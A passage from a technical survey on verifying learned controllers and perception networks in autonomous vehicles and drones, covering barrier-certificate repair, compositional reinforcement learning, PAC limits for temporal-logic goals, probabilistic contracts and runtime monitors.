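A verifier needs a model of the system, which developers may not have. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, assume only that they can run the system and observe it. They start with two trained networks, one that controls the vehicle and one that serves as its barrier function B. To prove safety, B would have to meet these conditions:

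- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or positive, its rate of change plus B is at least zero.

The monitor estimates the rate of change from two successive observations. It flags unsafe states and states where B fails a condition, and both networks then train on them.

Checking the certificate catches mistakes earlier than watching for collisions. Suppose the certificate is B = p − v²/10 and the car accelerates at +2 from p = 16 and v = 10. Half a second later, B has fallen from 6 to −1.35, a rate of −14.7 per second. Since −14.7 + 6 is negative, the monitor flags the original state while the cars are still 10.75 m apart. A monitor that records only collisions would add the state at impact, well after the wrong decision.

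Yu and colleagues also built a predictive monitor, which estimates the shortest time in which the vehicle could violate a condition and warns if that time is too short. They tested both monitors on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. Each monitor ran on 1,000 flights before retraining. The table gives averages over 50 further flights.

| Method | Violations found for retraining | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time satisfying the rate condition |
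|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Collision monitor | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, strictest setting for warnings | 146 | 99.06% | 100% | 90.11% |
| Predictive monitor, loosest setting for warnings | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

The collision monitor found more violations than the certificate monitor but improved the drone less. Even 146 states chosen by the predictive monitor gave almost the best result, so the choice of states seems to matter more than their number.

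A controller that is safe 99.13% of the time still spends about one second of a two-minute flight in the unsafe set, compared with about seven seconds before repair. The repaired barrier function also failed its rate condition at least 8% of the time, so it does not prove the controller safe. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee and could in principle make a controller worse, although this never happened in their experiments. They recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

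In a second simulation, a ship's controller was already almost perfectly safe, but its barrier function often failed the conditions. Yu and colleagues kept the controller and retrained only the barrier function. After two rounds, with 15,000 and then 20,000 monitored runs, far fewer violations remained.

### Splitting a task into subtasks

None of these methods has the intermediate specifications of stepwise refinement. Developers can introduce them by splitting the task and training a separate network for each part. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2022) give each subtask an entry condition, an exit condition and a minimum probability of success. A motorway trip might be split into joining the traffic, following a car and leaving at an exit. The first network would have to finish in a state from which the second can follow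 a car safely.

The entry and exit conditions play the same role as the intermediate condition in the refinement law for sequences. Developers can train each network separately because its specification contains nothing about how the others work. Because the networks are trained, someone still has to verify or test each one.

If three independent subtasks each succeed with probability 0.95, the whole trip succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. To reach 0.9 overall, each subtask must succeed with probability of about 0.966, the cube root of 0.9.

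These products are lower bounds only if each network reaches its success probability from every state that satisfies its entry condition, not just on average over those states. Suppose the second network succeeds from 95% of its entry states and always fails from the rest. If the first network always ends in one of the bad states, the trip never succeeds, even though both networks do well when tested separately.

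#### When a subtask fails

A network may not reach its required probability in the available training time. In Neary and colleagues' method, a planner then records the probability the network achieved and calculates new requirements for the others. If the second network reaches only 0.93, the other two need about 0.984 each, because 0.93 × 0.984² is about 0.9. If it reaches only 0.88, the overall probability cannot reach 0.9, however much the others improve.

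If a network cannot learn to meet its specification, the planner can look for another route. Neary and colleagues trained networks to cross different parts of a labyrinth, and the planner avoided the parts that the networks could not learn to cross reliably. It also saved training time by skipping networks that the chosen route did not need. Failure therefore changes the specifications as well as the networks, much as a programmer returns to an earlier refinement step when the current one cannot be completed.

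Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) combine planning and training in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. Their method, DiRL, translates a specification into a graph. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is the subtask of moving from one region to another. DiRL trains a network for each edge it explores and uses a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the route most likely to succeed.

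A shortest-path algorithm can find the route most likely to be completed if each edge is weighted by −ln(probability), because adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. For example, three edges at 0.95 have a total weight of 0.154, while two edges at 0.9 and 0.98 have a total weight of 0.126. The second route is therefore better, with a success probability of 0.882 instead of 0.857.

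DiRL trains each network from the states that the preceding networks actually reach. This reduces the mismatch between testing the networks separately and running the complete task, but the resulting probabilities are estimates for those states, not guarantees for every state in a region. Confirming such estimates also takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a network succeeds at least 96.6% of the time requires 87 trials without a failure, and more if any trial fails.

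### Which goals an agent can learn from finite samples

An agent learning in an unknown environment faces a limit that better losses or decomposition cannot remove. The usual standard for learning with a guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must find a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

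In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a goal in linear temporal logic meets this standard in all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met it. "The cars do not touch during the next 100 cycles" is finitary, but "the cars never touch" and "the car eventually reaches its exit" are not.

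Their argument uses two environments that differ in one detail. The agent starts in a waiting state with two actions, and each action usually leaves it there. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that always chooses the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually.

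Until the agent leaves the waiting state at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. Yang and colleagues show that for δ below one half, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 160 samples for p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The agent doesn't know p, so no fixed number of samples is always enough. They extend the argument to every goal that is not finitary.

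A deadline changes the result because it makes rare events matter less. Suppose p = 0.0001 and the goal is to avoid the trap. Over 100 steps, an agent that always chooses the wrong action has only about a 1% chance of reaching the trap, so it is nearly optimal even if it never discovers its mistake. Without a deadline, the same agent is certain to reach the trap eventually.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms in the two-action environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As the theorem predicts, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

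#### Ways around the limit

Yang and colleagues suggest using goals with deadlines, accepting a best-effort error bound that may prove useless, assuming more about the environment, or changing the meaning of the goal.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume more about the environment. Their algorithm takes as input a number T, the ε-recurrence time. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has settled into a set of states it will never leave and has visited each of them at least twice. A trace of that length is therefore usually enough to determine what the agent will do forever. Given T, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially.

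The bound can still be very large. In one example from Perez and colleagues, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The model had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. By their formula, the algorithm must sample an action in a state about 71 million times before it treats that action's probabilities there as known. Training took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, but the theorem only guarantees a result within 6ε, or 30 percentage points, of the best. They conclude that far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

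Changing the goal can also make it learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that a goal is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, which roughly means that events far in the future have little effect on the score. Discounting gives a goal this property. For example, if reaching the exit at step t earns 0.99ᵗ, reaching it at step 500 earns less than 0.01.

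However, optimising a discounted goal can lead to a different policy. A route that reaches the exit after 10 steps with probability 0.8, and otherwise never reaches it, has an expected score of 0.72. A route that always reaches it after 50 steps scores 0.61. The first route therefore scores higher, even though the second is more likely to satisfy "eventually reaches the exit".

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original goal but gives up the fixed number of samples. Its algorithm works in stages. At stage k, it sets three values to 1/2ᵏ: the permitted error, the permitted failure probability and a guess at the smallest transition probability in the environment. If the true smallest probability is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards.

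The permitted error eventually becomes smaller than the difference between the best policy and the next best, and from then on every successful stage returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage onwards the algorithm returns only optimal policies. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem because that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the agent cannot determine whether it has been reached.

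## Components whose specification is partial or missing

The proofs and training methods described so far start from a formula, such as the envelope's inequality. Nobody has such a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Refinement compares a component with its specification, so it is undefined for a network that has no specification, however well the network performs.

Developers often train a network because they cannot write down the task. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since verifying the network requires the same definition that developers could not write. For networks that process camera images, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, attribute the difficulty to the inputs, which the specification has to describe as constraints.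 Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, count 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. A precondition would have to separate the images that show a pedestrian from the rest.

### A rule for the whole system

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, agree that a formal specification of human-like perception is very hard to write, and perhaps impossible. But they point out that engineers can usually specify the whole system precisely. For automatic emergency braking, their rule is

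G(the car is moving → its distance to any obstacle exceeds Δ),

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. Nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like to write this rule.

For a network that only controls the vehicle, a safety rule for the whole system can be enough for a proof, without a separate specification of the network. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, verified a neural controller that steers a simulated car along a path. Their program fitted a candidate barrier function to simulated drives, and an SMT solver searched for states that violated its conditions. Each counterexample led to a new simulation and a better candidate. The final barrier function proved that the car stays in a safe region around the path for unlimited time. The method handled controllers with a thousand neurons.

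However, this network received the car's exact distance and angle from the path as inputs. If it had received camera images, the proof would also have needed a model of the image that each position produces, including the effects of light and weather.

Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have to verify large systems part by part, and that each part then needs its own specification. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on a network's inputs from the specification of the whole system, but these constraints only show where to look for counterexamples and do not specify the network.

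For the car in the running example, engineers can at least write down what the system needs from perception, such as "the reported gap is within 2 m of the true gap". This condition relates the network's output to the road without referring to the pixels. It is harder to prove that a camera network meets the condition, but a filter can use it without that proof.

### Enforcement with a wrong gap

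Suppose a perception network estimates the gap from camera images, and a filter uses this estimate to check the proposed acceleration. The true gap is 16 m, the network reports 18 m, and the closing speed is 10 m/s. Accelerating at +2 m/s² requires a gap of 17.35 m, so the filter permits it even though the true gap is too small.

Half a second later, the true gap is 10.75 m, less than the 12.1 m the car now needs to brake. If the network still overestimates the gap by 2 m, the filter receives a gap of 12.75 m and treats the state as safe, because it is enforcing the specification correctly on an incorrect measurement.

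A model monitor may also miss this error, because it compares each measurement with a prediction from the previous one, and a constant error doesn't change the difference between them. The model predicts that the reported gap will shrink from 18 m to 12.75 m, and it does. The monitor would detect a sudden jump in the error.

Engineers can repair the filter if they know a bound on the error. If the reported gap is never more than 2 m too large, the filter can subtract 2 m from it before checking the inequality. The table shows the highest acceleration the filter then permits when the true gap is 16 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s.

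| Reported gap (m) | Limit without the correction (m/s²) | Limit after subtracting 2 m (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.91 | −2.85 |
| 16 | 0.87 | −0.91 |
| 18 | +2 (unsafe) | 0.87 |

The corrected gap is never larger than the true one, so any acceleration it permits is safe. The error can vary between cycles, and a low estimate may rule out every acceleration even though the true state satisfies the invariant. The filter should then apply full braking, which is still safe.

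Allowing for the network's error lengthens the following distance. Even when the network is exactly right, the car has to brake at 0.91 m/s² in a state where it could safely have held its speed. Holding a closing speed of 10 m/s for another cycle requires a reported gap of more than 17 m instead of 15 m. If the error grows with distance, so does the extra gap required. At 20 m/s, holding speed takes a gap of 50 m, and a network that may overestimate the gap by an eighth would have to report more than 56.25 m.

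Errors in speed can matter more than errors in distance. If the true closing speed is 11 m/s instead of 10 m/s, holding speed takes 2.6 m more distance (17.6 m instead of 15 m). The filter therefore also needs a bound on the speed error.

Subtracting an error bound from the network's distance estimate does not help when the network misses a car or pedestrian ahead and reports a clear road. The error is then as large as the sensor's range, and a filter that allowed for an error that large would never let the car move.

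### Where an error bound can come from

A manufacturer may guarantee a sensor's accuracy, but usually only under stated conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar has a guaranteed error bound if the car ahead is at least a certain width, and the laser has one if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The braking rule adds the error bound to its threshold, which has the same effect as subtracting it from the measured gap.

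The system uses the median of the three readings. If two of them are within the bound, the median is too, because it lies between those two. With a true gap of 16 m, the radar might report 15.5 m, the laser 16.4 m and the camera 25 m, giving a median of 16.4 m. The error bound therefore holds under the sensors' stated conditions for any camera network, even one that misses the car ahead.

This arrangement does not need a specification for the learned part because the guarantee does not depend on it. In snow, the laser's guarantee no longer applies, and the median can be wrong if the camera is wrong as well. Engineers then need other evidence about how the sensors perform together.

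### Contracts with probabilities

ScenicProver, built by Vin and colleagues, combines different kinds of evidence using contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee. For each contract, the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that a random drive satisfies it, and a confidence level for that bound. A proof checked by the theorem prover Lean gives a probability of 1. Simulated drives give a statistical bound, and users can also enter a figure they have reason to believe.

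The tool's refinement rule transfers a bound from one contract to another. The contract (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if, on every trace, A₂ implies A₁ and (A₁ → G₁) implies (A₂ → G₂).

For example, the contract "if it is dry, the error is at most 1 m" refines "if it is dry and the car ahead is at least 1.5 m wide, the error is at most 2 m". If at least 97% of drives satisfy the stricter contract, at least 97% also satisfy the weaker one, with the same confidence.

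When the system depends on several components, the tool adds the maximum failure rates their bounds allow to limit how often at least one component fails. This limit holds however the failures overlap, because the worst case is that no two coincide. If perception meets its contract in at least 96% of drives and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%, at most 4% + 1% = 5% of drives involve a failure, so both contracts are met in at least 95%.

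A new operation, the weak merge, divides the drives by their conditions. In the braking example, both sensor guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated conditions, and a proof covered those drives. The tool could therefore run all its simulations on the other 65%. If at least 93% of those drives satisfied the contract, then at least 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93, or about 95.5%, of all drives would satisfy it.

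After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues' combined method gave a bound of 94.59% for keeping a safe distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system for the same time, both at 99.8% confidence. The combined method exceeded 91.55% after only 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bounds were 99.81% with the combined method and 99.61% with whole-system testing.

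The method makes better use of a test budget, but a bound of 94.59% still allows about one drive in 18 to violate the rule. The bound is also an average over simulated drives, so it does not show refinement in every state. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, that the sensor guarantees are true and that the brakes perform as required in at least 99% of drives.

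Contracts also limit how much work developers have to repeat. If they retrain the camera network, they need new evidence about perception, but the proof about the braking rule remains valid.

### Partial specifications of a network

Even without a full specification, engineers can often state some properties that a good network should have. Seshia and colleagues list several:

- Robustness requires that a small change to an input does not change the output.
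- Semantic invariance requires the same answer for inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, for example when a car appears in another part of the image.
- Monotonicity requires that more of one thing never leads to less of another. A larger gap at the same closing speed should not make the car brake harder, for example.

None of these properties determines the right answer. A detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust and invariant. If developers required robustness for every possible image, only a detector that gives the same answer for every image could pass, because a series of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, and none of those changes would be allowed to alter the answer.

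When a component lacks a full specification, verification usually focuses on the regions around inputs whose correct label is known. Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped similar inputs with the same label and used a verifier to check the region around each group. They applied this method to ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs, they proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of these they ruled out only particular wrong labels.

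#### Patterns of neuron activation

Regions around known inputs tend to be small. In an ACAS Xu example from Geng and colleagues, the regions around three reference points covered only 4.23% of the inputs for which the advice was "weak left".

Their alternative describes a set of inputs by which neurons are active. A pattern marks each neuron as active, inactive or irrelevant. A program finds a pattern shared by many inputs of one class, and a verifier tries to prove that every input with this pattern receives the same label. To cover more inputs, the program marks more neurons as irrelevant as long as the proof still succeeds. Patterns learned from the whole "weak left" region covered 26.36% of it, and simplifying them raised the coverage to 32.43%.

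In the original two-neuron network for the car, for example, the first neuron is active when the gap exceeds 2v, and the second when the gap exceeds 2v + 7. The car brakes fully whenever the first neuron is inactive, whatever the second neuron does. A verifier could also prove that the car accelerates at +2 whenever both neurons are active. But at a gap of 48 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, both are active and +2 is unsafe. Proving a pattern establishes what the network does for a set of inputs, but someone still has to judge whether that behavior is right.

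Geng and colleagues also found patterns in VGG-19, a large image classifier, but current verifiers cannot check them on a network of that size.

#### Specifications extracted from older algorithms

When a network replaces a trusted algorithm, the old algorithm's behaviour can suggest a specification. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) present SpecTRA, a tool that derives specifications from such reference algorithms. It divides the inputs into small regions and keeps those where every reference algorithm has been observed often and all of them avoid some of the possible outputs. It then merges neighbouring regions into boxes. Each box becomes a precondition, and the outputs that the references chose there become the postcondition.

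SpecTRA was tested on Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video. Using two older algorithms as references, it produced 30 specifications. One of them requires a low bit rate (300 or 750 kilobits per second) when the player has only four to five seconds of video in reserve and recent downloads were slow. The table shows a verifier's results for three versions of the network, with a limit of ten minutes per specification.

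| Version of Pensieve | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Some violations look like real faults. For example, the large network chose the highest bit rate with one four-second piece of video in reserve and a slow download just before, while one of the older algorithms chose the lowest. Other violations might be improvements, since developers train the network to outperform its predecessors. One of the reference algorithms also broke the specifications in 13% of the test observations they covered. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements.

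SpecTRA produced one specification for Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data, and the verifier timed out on all three versions.

SpecTRA needs a trusted algorithm to observe. Video streaming has several, but pedestrian recognition has no obvious equivalent, so SpecTRA cannot help where the objection is strongest.

### Checking a contract's assumption at run time

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, so the system should detect that failure at runtime. A monitor can do this if the assumption concerns something the system can compute or measure before it has to act.

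Păsăreanu and colleagues prove contracts over regions of the input space. One contract guarantees the advice "clear of conflict" for every input within a distance of 0.28 from a given point. A run-time guard can calculate how far each new input is from such points and call for a fail-safe action if the input lies outside every proved region. If the regions are small, though, the guard would intervene often.

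The sensor conditions in ScenicProver's example are harder to check. A rain sensor could show when the laser's guarantee no longer applies, but the radar's guarantee depends on the width of the car ahead. If the system gets this width from the camera network, the check relies on the component that has no guarantee.

A monitor cannot directly check that the reported gap is within 2 m of the true one, because the system has no access to the true gap, but it can compare two sensors. If both are within 2 m of the truth, they differ by at most 4 m, so if they read 18 m and 13 m, at least one is outside its bound. Readings of 18 m and 16 m do not show that either sensor is within its bound, since both could be wrong in the same direction. A single drive also cannot show whether ScenicProver's simulated drives were representative of real ones.

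### Monitors for perception networks

When no one can state the assumption as a formula, engineers can train or calibrate a monitor to recognise inputs on which the network may fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such monitors into three kinds.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the car | Errors it can miss |
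|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | whether conditions match those the engineers specified | heavy rain | errors under permitted conditions |
| Out-of-distribution | whether the input differs from the training data | an unfamiliar type of vehicle | errors on familiar inputs |
| Out-of-model-scope | whether this network is likely to be wrong on this input | the car ahead vanishes between two images | errors that resemble normal behaviour |

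Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a detector for European traffic signs to illustrate the difficulty. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign belongs to the domain but may appear in too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that was in the training data. In that case, a monitor that only compares inputs with the training data has no basis for raising an alarm.

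Dario and colleagues likewise report that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, because a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. Most of the methods they review were designed for classifying whole images. Very few deal with object detection, which a car needs to locate other vehicles and pedestrians.

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how the system should respond to an alarm. In the running example's model, full braking is safe even without a reading of the gap, as long as the car still satisfies the invariant when the alarm comes. Frequent false alarms would make this response impractical, and on a real road they could endanger the cars behind.
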